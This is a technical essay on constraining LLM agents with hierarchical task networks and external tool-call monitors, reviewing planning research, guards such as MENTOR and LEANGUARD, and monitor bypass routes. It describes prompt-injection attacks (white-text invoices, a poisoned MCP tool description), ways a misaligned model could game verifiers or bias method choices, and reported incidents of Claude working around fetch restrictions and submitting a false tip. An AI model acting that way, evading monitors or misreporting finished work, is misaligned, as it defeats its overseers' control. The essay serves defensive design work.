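Good output quality also doesn't guarantee safety. Method D, with its catch-all investigation step, can have correct syntax, working bindings and templates that all resolve, and still permit the white-text attack. The htn-creator experiment had no attacker, unlike the tests that Tiffany and colleagues ran on Sapien's policies.

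### Errors in generated planning models

Puerta-Merino and colleagues built L2HP, a software framework for generating hierarchical planning models with language models. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash 2,270 planning problems in English from the PlanBench dataset. The language model had to formalise each problem once in PDDL, the standard language for planning without a hierarchy, and once in HDDL, its extension for HTN planning.

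| Share of all problems | PDDL | HDDL |
|---|---|---|
| Software could parse the output | 33.4% | 39.8% |
| The planning model had valid syntax | 20.3% | 1.3% |
| The planner found a plan | 17.7% | 0.7% |

The HDDL results are poor partly because PlanBench fully describes the actions but gives no hierarchy, so the model had to invent every method. Gemini 2.0 Flash is also well behind current models, and the htn-creator results suggest that a newer model with better instructions can do far more.

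A more lasting problem, which the table can't show, is that the planner sometimes finds a plan even though the planning model is wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a method for moving a block to the table omits the step that lifts the block off the stack, and the planner still returns a plan. Comparing that plan with a known correct one doesn't establish whether the model is right, because a wrong model can produce the same plan by coincidence and a faithful model can produce a different one.

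*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, argues that translating requirements into formal language is the bottleneck for verifying agents. If the formal model is wrong, checking a plan against it gives false assurance. The survey reports that on one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL correctly represented the task described.

Those figures come from *Planetarium*, by Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024). They found that GPT-4o wrote problem descriptions that software could parse in 96.1% of cases and that a planner could solve in 94.4%, but that only 24.8% matched the task. The 34.2% is for a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B that they trained on the benchmark's data. Planetarium tests only problem files, which contain the objects, the starting state and the goal. The model is given the actions and writes no methods,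 so the figures are weak evidence of whether a model can write a method library.

They are also out of date. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on samples of about 60 Planetarium problems. GPT-5.5 got 93–98% right and Claude Opus 4.7 got all of them right.

Writing the actions is closer to what a library's author has to do. In *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu compared three ways of generating actions, using nine models and about 100 domains. After up to three rounds of correction, 87–93% of the results on average had valid syntax. Preconditions were the weakest component, averaging 57–64 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing and surplus items. The researchers suggest that ordinary descriptions usually state what an action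 does but leave its requirements implicit.

Forgotten preconditions are a serious weakness in a security limit, because each one may let the assistant do more than the method's author intended, such as pay a duplicate bill.

Testing whether a planner can solve the problem won't reveal a missing precondition. Deleting a precondition never makes a solvable problem unsolvable, because any plan that could run with it can still run without it. A procedure that revises a model until the planner succeeds may therefore stop while the model is still too permissive.

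Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, use such a procedure, which ends as soon as one planner solves one sample problem. They also compared the results with the true models of ten standard domains and found that their system had recovered 98–99% of the preconditions and 97% of the effects. These scores are much better than the earlier ones, although the two studies used different domains and measures. The comparison does not penalise anything the system wrongly added, and a surplus effect can make extra sequences possible. A recovery rate of 98% also leaves out one precondition in fifty, and a single important omission is enough for an attacker to exploit.

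A second model may not be a reliable reviewer. Rosa and colleagues checked 24 verdicts from a GPT-4.1-mini reviewer by hand and agreed with 13. The reviewer had accepted three of the seven unfaithful translations and rejected eight of the seventeen faithful ones. A stronger model would presumably do better, but it may make the same mistake as the author if it reads the same misleading material.

### How the limit can fail before a run begins

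Suppose suppliers often ask the accounts department for a copy of the original order. A developer adds method E, which consists of `read_invoice`, `search_mail`, `read_mail` and `send_mail`. Its bindings use the invoice's order reference as the search term and the invoice's contact address as the recipient.

An attacker can now send a bill with "bank details" as the order reference and their own address as the contact. The assistant searches the mailbox for bank details, opens a message and sends it to the attacker. This achieves the main aim of the white-text attack without needing hidden text or a model that obeys injected instructions. The monitor allows all four calls because the library contains them.

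An expert could write method E as easily as a model could. The developer can repair it by taking the recipient's address from the company's supplier records and restricting the search to messages exchanged with that supplier. Both changes are in the bindings, so a reviewer who read only the list of tool calls would probably miss the problem.

An outsider can also influence the library without sending an invoice. Suppose `look_up_supplier` belongs to an outside company that runs a supplier directory as an MCP server. A model writing the library reads the server's description of the tool. A dishonest operator could add a sentence to that description claiming that customers must email the invoice and their own account details to a confirmation address before any payment. If the model acts on this claim, it will put `send_mail` before `pay` in methods A and B.

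A reviewer who compares the methods with the department's real procedure should spot the extra email, but one who checks only that the plan runs would miss it. After approval, the monitor would enforce the attacker's step and block an assistant that tried to pay without sending the email. Dantas and colleagues warn that verification components are themselves targets for attack, and found no systematic tests of whole verification systems against adversaries.

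The same description is more dangerous to an agent that plans each request separately, because its model may read the description every time, giving the operator repeated chances to influence a plan that nobody reviews. Planning before reading outside data offers little protection if the tool descriptions are outside data too.

The operator could instead wait until after the review, then change the program behind `look_up_supplier` so that it returns the operator's own account number. The library and the sequence of calls would stay as the reviewer approved them, but the payment would go to the operator. Jacopin and colleagues ran local copies of their eight servers, and a department that does this can at least control when the code changes. But the answers still come from outside databases, so the department would also need to keep its own list of suppliers' account numbers.

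## Checking each tool call against the network

A method library limits an agent only if something outside the model enforces it. If a developer puts methods A, B and C in the assistant's instructions and asks it to follow them, the model reads them along with the invoice, the user's request and the rest of its input. The methods can influence which tool call the model makes, but the call runs whether or not it fits one of them. A monitor outside the model can enforce the methods by refusing calls that don't fit.

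### How well agents follow the plans they declare

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) compared plans used as advice with plans enforced by code, in tests with no attacker. They tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B under three conditions. With no plan, the model worked in a free-form loop. With a declared plan, it wrote a plan that was added to the input of the same loop. With an enforced plan, it chose one of four kinds of plan, and ordinary code controlled how the agent carried it out. The four kinds were a fixed list of steps, a list that the agent revises as it goes, a hierarchy of subgoals, and a search that tries several plans and keeps the best result.

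A program then checked whether the agents with declared plans had carried out the steps in order. The ranges in this table cover the three models.

| Tasks | Runs that kept the declared order | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of 8–10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (134 tasks in a simulated home) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 0–1% |
| Mind2Web (1,341 web tasks) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 9–13% |
| SWE-bench Verified (500 software repairs) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 6–21% |
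| WebArena (204 web tasks) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 18–52% |

The exact percentages are uncertain because it is often unclear whether an action counts as carrying out a step. On 100 ALFWorld runs, the program's agreement with two human annotators was 0.31 and 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.35. The test was also lenient by security standards, since it ignored extra actions between the steps. An accounts assistant that was supposed to read an invoice, look up the supplier and pay would have passed even if it had deleted a message after reading the invoice.

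Enforcing the plan also usually helped the agents finish their tasks. DeepSeek completed 44% of ALFWorld tasks with no plan, 48% with a declared plan and 72% with an enforced plan of the kind it chose. Always using search raised this to 92%, but search also gives the agent several attempts. The fixed list of steps, which is the closest of the four to a fixed task network, reached 56%. On SWE-bench the differences were much smaller: 38% with no plan, 36% with a declared plan and 42% with an enforced one.

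Enforcing a plan's structure is weaker than checking every tool call. In the hierarchical version, code controls the order of the subgoals, but separate workers decide how to achieve each one. A security monitor has to check the individual calls.

### The monitor's procedure

The monitor holds the method library, the starting task and a record of the calls made so far. It does the following for each call the model proposes:

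1. It works out which calls could come next in some permitted sequence that begins with the recorded calls.
2. If the proposed call is one of these, the monitor passes it to the tool. Otherwise it blocks the call and reports this to the model.
3. After an allowed call, it adds the call and its result to the record, updates the facts and discards any method that no longer fits.

When the model tries to stop, the monitor can also check whether the record forms a complete sequence. If the agent may replan, the monitor needs a rule about who can authorise changes to the plan it holds.

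For a single invoice, the procedure works as follows.

| Calls so far | Methods that still fit | Calls allowed next |
|---|---|---|
| None | A, B, C | `read_invoice` |
| `read_invoice` | A, B, C | `look_up_supplier` |
| `read_invoice`, `look_up_supplier` | A, B, C | `pay`, `request_approval`, `send_mail` |
| `read_invoice`, `look_up_supplier`, `request_approval` | B | `pay` |
| All four calls of method B | B, now complete | None |

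If white text in the invoice causes the model to call `search_mail`, the monitor blocks the call. Rewording the white text makes no difference, because the monitor doesn't use the text to decide.

A list of allowed tools is a much weaker check than the network. Suppose the company requires approval for large bills, so method A isn't available for them. Method B needs both `request_approval` and `pay`, so both must be on the list. What the list allows doesn't depend on earlier calls, so it allows `pay` even before `request_approval`. The network allows only one of the 4! = 24 possible orders of method B's four calls, while the list allows all of them.

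A call to `request_approval`, even in the right order, shows only that the assistant asked for approval. If the manager says no, a monitor that checks only tool names will still allow `pay`. The designer should give `pay` the precondition "bill approved", and the monitor should record that fact only when the approval system returns a yes for that bill.

Recursive methods need more bookkeeping. When the assistant finishes an invoice inside ClearInbox, the monitor has to return to the method that called for HandleInvoice. An Earley parser, an algorithm for reading context-free grammars from left to right, can do this. Pantůčková and Barták (2023), in *Using Earley Parser for Recognizing Totally Ordered Hierarchical Plans*, use one to infer an agent's overall task from its first few actions. The parser marks how far each method has progressed:

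HandleInvoice → `read_invoice`, `look_up_supplier` • `request_approval`, `pay`

The dot separates the finished steps from the remaining ones, and three operations update it. If a compound task comes next, the predictor adds all the methods for that task, each with its dot at the start. If an action comes next and the agent performs it, the scanner moves the dot past it. If a dot reaches the end of a method, the completer moves the dot past that compound task in the method above. A monitor can use this record to allow only actions that come directly after a dot. Once the assistant has paid one invoice, the completer marks HandleInvoice as done within ClearInbox, and the predictor makes `read_invoice` available again.

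This parser handles only strictly ordered methods. For partly ordered networks, Tang and Bercher describe an algorithm called progression, which tracks the current state and the remaining tasks. It picks a task that doesn't have to wait for any other. If the task is an action, the algorithm applies it to the state and removes it from the network. If the task is compound, it is replaced with a method's subtasks. A monitor could keep every version of the remaining network that fits the calls so far, and block a call that can't come next in any of them. The number of versions can grow quickly when many tasks are unordered.

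### How hard the checks are

Three similar questions about a network differ greatly in difficulty.

| Question | Networks in general | Restricted networks |
|---|---|---|
| Is this finished run a permitted sequence? | NP-complete | Polynomial time if all methods are strictly ordered |
| Can this partial run still be completed? | Undecidable | Decidable for regular and tail-recursive networks |
| Does any permitted sequence exist? | Undecidable | PSPACE-complete for regular networks, EXPSPACE-complete for tail-recursive ones |

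Checking a finished run is called plan verification. Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015), in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification*, proved that it is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. It remains NP-complete even without preconditions, effects or recursion, and with only two levels of decomposition.

The hard part is working out which task each action belongs to. The proof encodes a known hard problem, vertex cover, which asks whether k points in a graph can touch every edge. Each edge becomes a compound task that the planner can replace with an action for either of its endpoints. The run contains exactly as many copies of each point's action as the graph has edges. Other tasks use up every copy for all but k points, so the planner must replace each edge task with an action for one of those k points. The run is therefore valid only if those k points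 touch every edge.

An accounts department can mostly avoid this problem by including the invoice number in each call, so that the monitor can check each invoice separately. If the log records only tool names and the assistant works on several invoices in no fixed order, the monitor has to guess which invoice each `pay` was for.

Strictly ordered methods also make verification easier, because they behave like a context-free grammar. *On Total-Order HTN Plan Verification with Method Preconditions* (Lin, Behnke and colleagues, 2023) adapts the standard CYK parsing algorithm to verify such plans. The algorithm first splits long methods into pairs. Method B becomes `read_invoice` followed by X, where X is `look_up_supplier` followed by Y, and Y is `request_approval` followed by `pay`. It then fills in a table showing which tasks could have produced each stretch of the run. It finds Y in the last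 two calls, X in the last three and HandleInvoice in all four. Before it enters a task in the table, it checks that the method's preconditions held at the start of that stretch.

CYK suits an audit after the run, while an Earley parser can check calls as they arrive. The Earley parser's running time grows at most in proportion to the grammar's size times the cube of the number of calls. Handling ten invoices with method B takes 40 calls, and 40³ is 64,000, so with a small library the check should take far less time than the model needs to write a call.

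Deciding whether a partial run can still be completed is harder. An empty run is also a partial run, as Behnke and colleagues point out, so a program that could always decide this could also decide whether any plan exists, which is undecidable. A program can search for a way to finish and will eventually find one if it exists, but otherwise it may search forever.

A monitor can still enforce the methods without settling this question. It can check that the calls so far are the start of a sequence the methods can produce, and that the next action's preconditions hold. An agent that passes these checks may still reach a point where no permitted call remains. This matters little if the agent has only read an invoice, but it could be serious if it has ordered goods and now cannot pay for them.

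Restricting recursion makes both questions decidable. In a regular network, each method and the starting network contain at most one compound task, and that task comes last. Deciding whether a plan exists is then PSPACE-complete, so it needs only a polynomial amount of memory but may take a very long time. Tail-recursive networks allow more compound tasks by ranking them. The last task in a method may have the same rank as the task the method breaks down, but any other compound subtasks must rank lower. Deciding whether a plan exists is then EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially.

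ClearInbox is tail-recursive because HandleInvoice ranks below it and the recursive call comes last. The designer can make it regular by writing the tool calls from methods A, B and C directly into three ClearInbox methods. Tang and Bercher's proof then shows that progression has to store a network of at most p + c + cm tasks, where the starting network has p actions and c compound tasks, and m is the size of the largest method. With p = 0, c = 1 and m = 5, the monitor never stores more than six tasks, however many invoices arrive.

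Small changes can remove these guarantees. Tang and Bercher show that plan existence stays PSPACE-complete if either the compound task comes first in some methods and last in others, or the methods remain regular but the starting network can take any form. With both changes, plan existence becomes undecidable.

Variables can also make verification hard. Lauer, Lin and Bercher (2025), in *Tight Bounds for Lifted HTN Plan Verification and Bounded Plan Existence*, studied networks whose variables the verifier has not yet replaced with particular objects. Even with strictly ordered methods, verification is then PSPACE-complete if every method has at least one subtask, and EXPTIME-complete if some methods have none. The proof relies on tasks with enough arguments to hold the entire memory of a simulated computer. The accounts library is much simpler. A method with one supplier variable expands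 into 200 versions for 200 suppliers, whereas one with ten would expand into about 10²³.

If a job needs interleaving, the designer can limit how much. Brand, Ganian and colleagues (2024), in *The Boundaries of Tractability in Hierarchical Task Network Planning*, show that checking a plan is NP-hard even for some networks made entirely of actions. Checking takes polynomial time if there is a fixed limit on how many tasks can be mutually unordered, not counting tasks with no ordering constraints. The result extends to compound tasks if their number, the size of the methods and the depth of decomposition also have fixed limits.

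A security monitor usually works best with a library of strictly ordered methods that have few variables and in which any recursion comes last. If jobs need to run in parallel, each should have its own network, and every call should include its job's identifier.

### Monitors that use other rule languages

A monitor can also enforce rules without a task network. *MENTOR* starts from a company manual, which a team of language-model agents translates into formal rules before deployment. In temporal logic, a rule that nobody may pay bill b before its approval would be:

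¬pay(b) W approved(b)

The W means "weak until", so the payment must not happen until the approval does, and must never happen if the approval never comes. Because the rule names the bill, approval of one bill doesn't permit payment of another.

MENTOR turns the temporal rules into a game on a finite graph, in which the agent chooses calls and the environment determines their results. At each point, the graph marks which calls would break a rule or make a later violation unavoidable, and which would bring the task closer to completion. A constraint solver checks each call's arguments. The monitor blocks forbidden calls, suggests a permitted one, and prevents the agent from stopping until every required step is done.

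This advice matters because agents often repeat blocked calls. On a set of retail tasks, Gemma 4 followed the manual in all five attempts on 16% of tasks. Three other guards raised this to 19–21%, and MENTOR raised it to 40%. On airline tasks, MENTOR raised GPT-5.4 mini from 34% to 61% and Claude Haiku 4.5 from 55% to 64%.

These experiments measured compliance with manuals and included no prompt injection. MENTOR also uses a language model to convert free-text tool results into labels for its rules, and an attacker could write a document to produce the wrong label. By default, MENTOR is more permissive than a task network because it allows any call that the rules don't exclude. If the manual never mentions deleting mail, the assistant is allowed to delete mail.

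Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, take a stricter approach. They write policies in the proof-checking language Lean. A policy has permits, requirements and prohibitions, and the monitor allows a call only if all of these hold:

- at least one permit covers the call;
- the call meets every requirement that applies to it;
- no prohibition applies;
- the monitor can evaluate every relevant rule without an error.

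The rules can refer to earlier events, such as whether the agent has already read an order. The facts they check come from the company's own systems, so an injected note claiming that the customer has agreed does not count as agreement. The monitor also records each call before running it, so the agent can't send a payment again while the first is still pending.

Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that the monitor allows a call only when the policy does. The proof doesn't show that the policy itself is right. A language model drafted the policies for their customer-service tests, and people corrected them.

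In those tests, five Qwen models without a guard carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbids. With LEANGUARD, the models still proposed forbidden calls, but the guard blocked all 1,613 before they ran. Task success was 72.7% without the guard and 70.9% when the guard gave reasons for blocking calls, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Success fell to 68.9% when the guard gave no reasons.

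The researchers also tested prompt injection on a benchmark called DTap, using a policy that allowed the agent to read but not to write.

| DTap result, all five models | No guard | LEANGUARD |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injections that succeeded | 57.9% | 5.9% |
| Indirect injections that succeeded | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 53.1% | 12.5% |

Much of this protection came from blocking work that users wanted done. The telecom tasks give a fairer test, because they rarely require the agent to change anything. On those tasks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed stayed at about 75%. LEANGUARD does not check the agent's written replies. In customer service and travel, attacks that cause harm through the reply still succeeded in 30.2% of guarded runs, compared with 41.0% of unguarded ones.

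### Actions that never reach the monitor

LEANGUARD's guarantee holds only if every call with real consequences passes through the monitor. Security engineers call this requirement complete mediation, and it applies equally to a task network.

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) listed 15 routes by which an agent's actions can take effect, including calls to a remote tool server, direct network connections, scheduled jobs, and programs that keep running after a tool call ends. They then worked out which routes a monitor could check from different positions. The counts below leave out routes where this depends on the set-up.

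| Position of the monitor | Routes checked, of 15 | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of remote tool servers | 1 | The full tool request |
| Gateway that also handles local tool servers | 3 | The full tool request |
| Permission checks in the harness, the software that runs the model | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Operating system's kernel | 13 | Files and network addresses, but no tool names |

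A task-network monitor needs tool names and arguments, so it belongs in a gateway or the harness. However, five of the 15 routes bypass every position outside the kernel, so monitoring in both places would still miss them. A monitor in the kernel would cover more routes but would lack the information to determine which step of HandleInvoice is in progress.

To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues replayed 15 fixed actions and compared each monitor's log with what a separate sensor recorded in the kernel. A set-up with both harness permissions and a gateway checked all seven of the actions that were tool calls. The other eight, which included writing files, starting programs and opening network connections, took effect unchecked.

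A kernel monitor called ActPlane did almost the reverse, missing all seven tool calls and one network message. Together, the two set-ups would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, but the researchers didn't run them together. The actions covered only four of the 15 routes, so the rest of the analysis is untested. The researchers didn't use a language model, so the results show which routes are open but not how often an agent would use them. An action counts as checked if the monitor evaluated it, even if the monitor's decision was wrong.

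An assistant with eight narrow tools and no way to run its own commands has fewer ways to bypass the monitor than a coding agent. But if the software running the model also holds the bank password, any code that runs inside a step, such as a faulty program for opening attachments, could make a payment without calling `pay`. The department can keep the password in a separate payment service that accepts requests only from the monitor, and block the assistant's other network connections.

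## What the model still decides

Even if every tool call goes through the monitor, the model still makes decisions. It chooses between methods when more than one fits, supplies values for the calls, works out how to carry out any step that takes more than one call, and reports when such a step is finished. A misaligned model could abuse all four without proposing a call that the monitor would block.

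### Choosing a method

A classical planner chooses methods by testing their preconditions, but in the accounts assistant the model reads the invoice and chooses method A, B or C. The model could choose badly and still follow a permitted sequence. A model trying to clear the inbox could use method A for a bill that a manager should see. A model that favoured one supplier could query every bill from that supplier's competitors, so that they were always paid late.

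Whatever the reason for its choices, the model still can't pay before it has looked up a supplier, and it can't delete the message the bill came in. The precondition "bill outstanding" also stops it from paying twice.

The designer can narrow the choice further with preconditions that the monitor tests. If method A requires an amount below £1,000 and method B an amount of £1,000 or more, the model cannot choose between them. The monitor should take the amount from the company's own purchase order, because the model could misreport the figure on the invoice. Preconditions for method C are harder to write. A program can test for a missing order number, but some problems with a bill take judgement to recognise, and a model asked to make that judgement could deliberately get it wrong.

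A problem may not be visible in a single run. If a model needlessly queried one bill in ten, each query would look like reasonable caution, and the pattern would show only when someone compared many runs. Limits on a single run also reset with each invoice. If method A covers bills of just under £1,000 and 40 of them arrive in a day, the model can pay out almost £40,000 that no manager has seen. To cap the daily total, the monitor has to keep a record across runs.

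### Supplying the values

A library's author can fix a value in advance, have a binding copy it from an earlier result, let the model pick it from a list, or let the model write it freely. If the model writes the account number in `pay` freely, it can pay anyone with a bank account. If it picks from the company's 200 suppliers, it can pay only those suppliers, but 199 of them would be wrong. In method A, the bindings copy the number from the supplier lookup, so the model doesn't choose it.

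Free text is harder to avoid in `send_mail`, since the action is for writing messages. In method C, the designer could replace the free text with a few standard queries. The model might then send the wrong one, but it couldn't add another customer's bank details. `request_approval` needs similar care if the model writes the summary the manager reads, because a slanted summary could get a bad bill approved.

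Restrictions on values can have gaps, because a model that can only pick from a list can still convey the same information as it could in free text, though more slowly. Willison (2026) describes a rule that let the web-page tool in Anthropic's Claude chat open only exact addresses that the user had entered or that a companion search tool had returned. If an attacker persuaded the model to add the user's recent answers to the end of an address and visit it, the rule would block the visit. But Ayush Paul found that the tool also accepted addresses embedded in web pages. A page with one link for each letter of the alphabet could therefore let a model spell out a secret by opening the links in order.

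### ProcLLM, a network with large steps

In the accounts assistant, each primitive task is one tool call. Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2026) describe ProcLLM, an agent with much larger steps, in *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*. They built it at the US Naval Research Laboratory to test whether a task network helps a language model finish its work, not to contain the model.

The agent works in a small file system. It can read the user's request, a description of the problem and a description of the available tools. It can also write to a notes file, an answer file and, for some problems, a Python program called `solver.py`. The procedure is as follows:

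1. ProcLLM takes the first task on its list. If a method matches the task, it puts the method's subtasks in the task's place, and it repeats this until no method matches the first task.
2. It gives that task to the acting model, along with the notes and the result of the last action. The model replies with one of four actions: read, write, append or verify.
3. If the action is to read, write or append, ProcLLM carries it out. Whenever the model changes `solver.py`, ProcLLM also runs the program and returns its output and any errors.
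4. If the action is to verify, a verifying model reads the relevant files and judges whether the task is complete. If it is, ProcLLM removes the task and returns to step 1. Otherwise the acting model receives feedback and continues with the same task.

The run ends when the list is empty or after 100 rounds. For a travel request, the top-level task becomes four subtasks: understand the request, choose a departing flight, choose a returning flight and choose accommodation. The methods have no preconditions, and ProcLLM always uses the first one that matches, so the acting model never chooses the method.

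Hsiao and colleagues expect decomposition to help when

P(whole task) < P(κ₁) × P(κ₂) × … × P(κₙ)

Here κ₁ to κₙ are the subtasks, and each P is the model's probability of success. If an agent completes each of four subtasks 90% of the time, it completes all four about 66% of the time. The network then helps if the agent would succeed less than about 66% of the time without it. The formula assumes that success at one subtask doesn't depend on how the agent carried out the earlier ones. The researchers expect each probability on the right to rise because the model receives a shorter input, focused on one subtask.

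ProcLLM was tested on four benchmarks. One consisted of 43 simplified travel requests, and in another the agent had to find a dish it could make from a list of ingredients. The other two were Blocks World, a standard puzzle about restacking blocks, and a game in which the agent moves units around a graph to surround a target.

| Benchmark | Model | No network | Human-written network |
|---|---|---|---|
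| Travel: departing flight correct | GPT-oss-120b | 0% | 81.4% |
| Travel: both flights correct | GPT-oss-120b | 0% | 60.5% |
| Travel: both flights and hotel correct | GPT-oss-120b | 0% | 39.5% |
| Travel: both flights and hotel correct | Nemotron 70B | 0% | 11.6% |
| Recipes (20 requests) | GPT-oss-120b | 0% | 25% |
| Recipes (20 requests) | Nemotron 70B | 50% | 80% |
| Blocks World, harder puzzles | GPT-oss-120b | Under 5% | 70% |

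With the network, GPT-oss-120b got the departing flight right for 35 of the 43 travel requests, both flights for 26, and both flights and the hotel for 17. In the unit-movement game, the human-written network also raised success rates. At one of the harder settings, the smaller GPT-oss-20b with a network did better than GPT-oss-120b without one. Networks that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for the last two benchmarks led to better results than using no network, but the results were mixed when compared with those from human-written networks.

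The zeros are partly due to the agent's limited memory. According to the prompts printed in the preprint (Hsiao, Roberts and Smith, 2025), the acting model sees only the information from its latest action and must take notes. Without a network, GPT-oss-120b would keep rereading the request and the problem description without writing anything down until it ran out of rounds. The travel network includes subtasks for taking notes. An agent with a better memory, or a stronger model, would probably need the network less.

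### Why the network did not contain the code

ProcLLM's network controls which instruction the acting model receives next, but nothing in the procedure checks the model's actions against the current task. While the task is to choose a departing flight, the model can overwrite the final answer or rewrite `solver.py` for some other purpose. The only firm rule is that the model doesn't receive the next instruction until the verifying model accepts the current task. Each step is therefore like the Investigate step in method D, where the assistant could call any tool in any order.

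Hsiao and colleagues saw a consequence of this in their experiments. An acting model wrote a program that needed a Python library missing from the system. It added code that tried to install the library, although it could have switched to one that was available. The researchers had restricted the agent to an approved list of files but left its code unrestricted so that it could solve problems more creatively. They concluded that neither prompt restrictions nor those of a task network are "a sufficient guard against unintended agent behavior".

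The installation attempt was part of an ordinary write to `solver.py`. A monitor that checked every action against ProcLLM's network would have registered a permitted write to a permitted file, with a whole program as its argument. Because the network ordered the steps but didn't limit the code inside them, the program, once run, could do anything Python could do on that machine, without any further action for the monitor to check.

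Their conclusion holds for networks with steps like ProcLLM's. If the flight step were a single call to a search tool that accepted only an origin, a destination and a date, the model would have nowhere to put an installation command. The incident is only one case. The model was apparently trying to finish its task, but a model with a worse motive could use the same freedom.

### Working around a restriction

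Stronger models sometimes work around deliberate restrictions instead of stopping. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee. In other cases, Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered these actions much less serious than its earlier cybersecurity incidents. Because the report describes examples, it doesn't show how often models do this.

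A monitor that checked only the tool's name would allow every fetch through a shortened address. A list of forbidden addresses wouldn't be enough either, because a short address can redirect to a forbidden one. A list of permitted addresses would block the shortening service, as long as the service wasn't on the list and the tool didn't follow redirects to other sites.

Some steps are so broad that they include harmful actions, so the model needs no workaround to take them. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Filling in a form was a natural way to do that job, so a rule about the order of steps would not have prevented the tip. A tool that could read pages but not submit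 anything would have prevented it. According to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026), Anthropic has since removed live web access from its internal evaluations. This restriction works whatever the model's motive.

Keeping a model on its assigned task is not enough to prevent misaligned actions. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed the cybersecurity incidents and judged Claude's actions misaligned, even though the models were trying to solve their assigned exercises throughout. A task network with the single step "solve the exercise" would have allowed everything they did.

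### Reporting that a step is finished

When a step takes several actions, something has to determine when it ends. In ProcLLM, the acting model requests verification when it judges the task done, and the verifying model decides whether it is. A misaligned acting model can't move on to the next task just by declaring the current one complete, but it can influence what the verifying model reads.

In the sample method for choosing a departing flight, the verifying model has to check that the notes contain a suitable flight number and price. The method gives it the notes, the problem description and the user's request, but not the output of the flight search. An acting model could therefore invent a plausible flight, write it in the notes and pass the check. Hsiao and colleagues scored the final answers with simulators and tests that people had written, so an invented flight would count as a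 failure in their results. A deployed agent might have no such test, or might run it only after spending the money.

The acting model can also reword its notes and try again after a rejection. If the verifying model wrongly accepted an unfinished task 5% of the time and each attempt were independent, the acting model would have a better than even chance of getting an unfinished task accepted within 14 attempts. Limiting the number of attempts and then having a person look at the task would reduce this risk.

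When each step is a single call, the model doesn't need to report anything. The monitor can treat `pay` as finished when the bank confirms the payment and `request_approval` as finished when the approval system returns an answer. If a step must include several calls, the check should use evidence that the acting model can't edit. For the flight, a short program could look for the flight number and price in the search tool's own record.

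### Can a designer list every way to do a step?

In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, a paper for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Automated Planning and Scheduling, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues give reasons why it may not be possible to make every step a single tool call, which would be the obvious answer to these problems. In their design, a planner produces a short plan, such as booking a flight and then a hotel, and hands each action to a language-model agent that has its own tools. They compare the agent's tool calls to the refinement of an HTN task into smaller steps, but identify important differences.

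Listing every possible refinement may be infeasible. Even for a simple trip, a planner that represented every carrier, departure time and layover would need a very large planning model and might become too slow to be useful. Refinement also often depends on execution, because the agent has to query a booking service to see which flights exist before it can decide what to do next. Existing HTN planners may not accommodate this. The planner also doesn't fully control the refinement, because the agent behaves inconsistently and makes mistakes.

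In Daneshi and colleagues' case study, a booking agent based on Gemma 4 31B knew the traveller's budget, which the planner did not, and could choose a different item if the planned one cost too much. They call this a contradiction error, because the agent has successfully booked something that the plan didn't specify. Another kind of error is a booking whose time conflicts with another, such as a taxi that reaches the hotel at 7 p.m. for a 3 p.m. check-in. A monitoring module checks for both kinds of error only after the agent has made each booking, and starts replanning if it finds one. After a contradiction error, the planner keeps the unplanned item and fits the remaining steps around it.

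The argument about listing is weaker for tool calls than for flights. One method with two calls, `search_flights` and `book_flight`, covers every flight, so the method library doesn't need an entry for each one. The carrier and the time are values in the second call, and the designer can restrict them with a rule, such as a maximum price, without listing any flights.

An agent can't plan every detail in advance because some details depend on what it finds during execution, but a fixed library can allow for this. The monitor keeps options A, B and C open while the accounts assistant reads the invoice. The assistant then chooses among them, and the set of options stays the same throughout the run.

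The argument is strongest for open-ended work, such as investigating a discrepancy or writing a program. Even then, the designer needs to list sequences of calls only if some orders are more dangerous than others. In an Investigate step limited to lookup tools, no order is more dangerous than another.

### Finer steps, fewer tools or a sandbox

A designer who can't list every refinement can still limit a large step by dividing it into finer steps, giving it a narrow set of tools, or running it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. These measures have different effects on the two incidents described above.

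| Change | The attempt to install a library | Booking a flight that the plan didn't specify |
|---|---|---|
| Finer steps | Impossible if no step accepts code | Impossible if a binding supplies the flight number |
| A narrow set of tools for the step | Impossible in any step that can't write or run programs | Still possible, because the step needs the booking tool |
| A sandbox for the step | Fails if the library is available only over the internet | Still possible, because the booking has to reach the airline |

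Finer steps remove the most decisions from the model, but they take more work to write and leave the agent less able to adapt. If the flight number is fixed and the fare is over budget, a booking agent has to stop or follow a method someone wrote for that case. Finer steps can also be inefficient. In ProcLLM's recipe task, one function returns the dishes that use an ingredient and another returns the ingredients of a dish. With six ingredients and ten dishes for each, a search could take up to 66 calls, while a short program could do the whole search in one run. A developer could write that program in advance and offer it as a single tool, so the model supplies only the ingredients.

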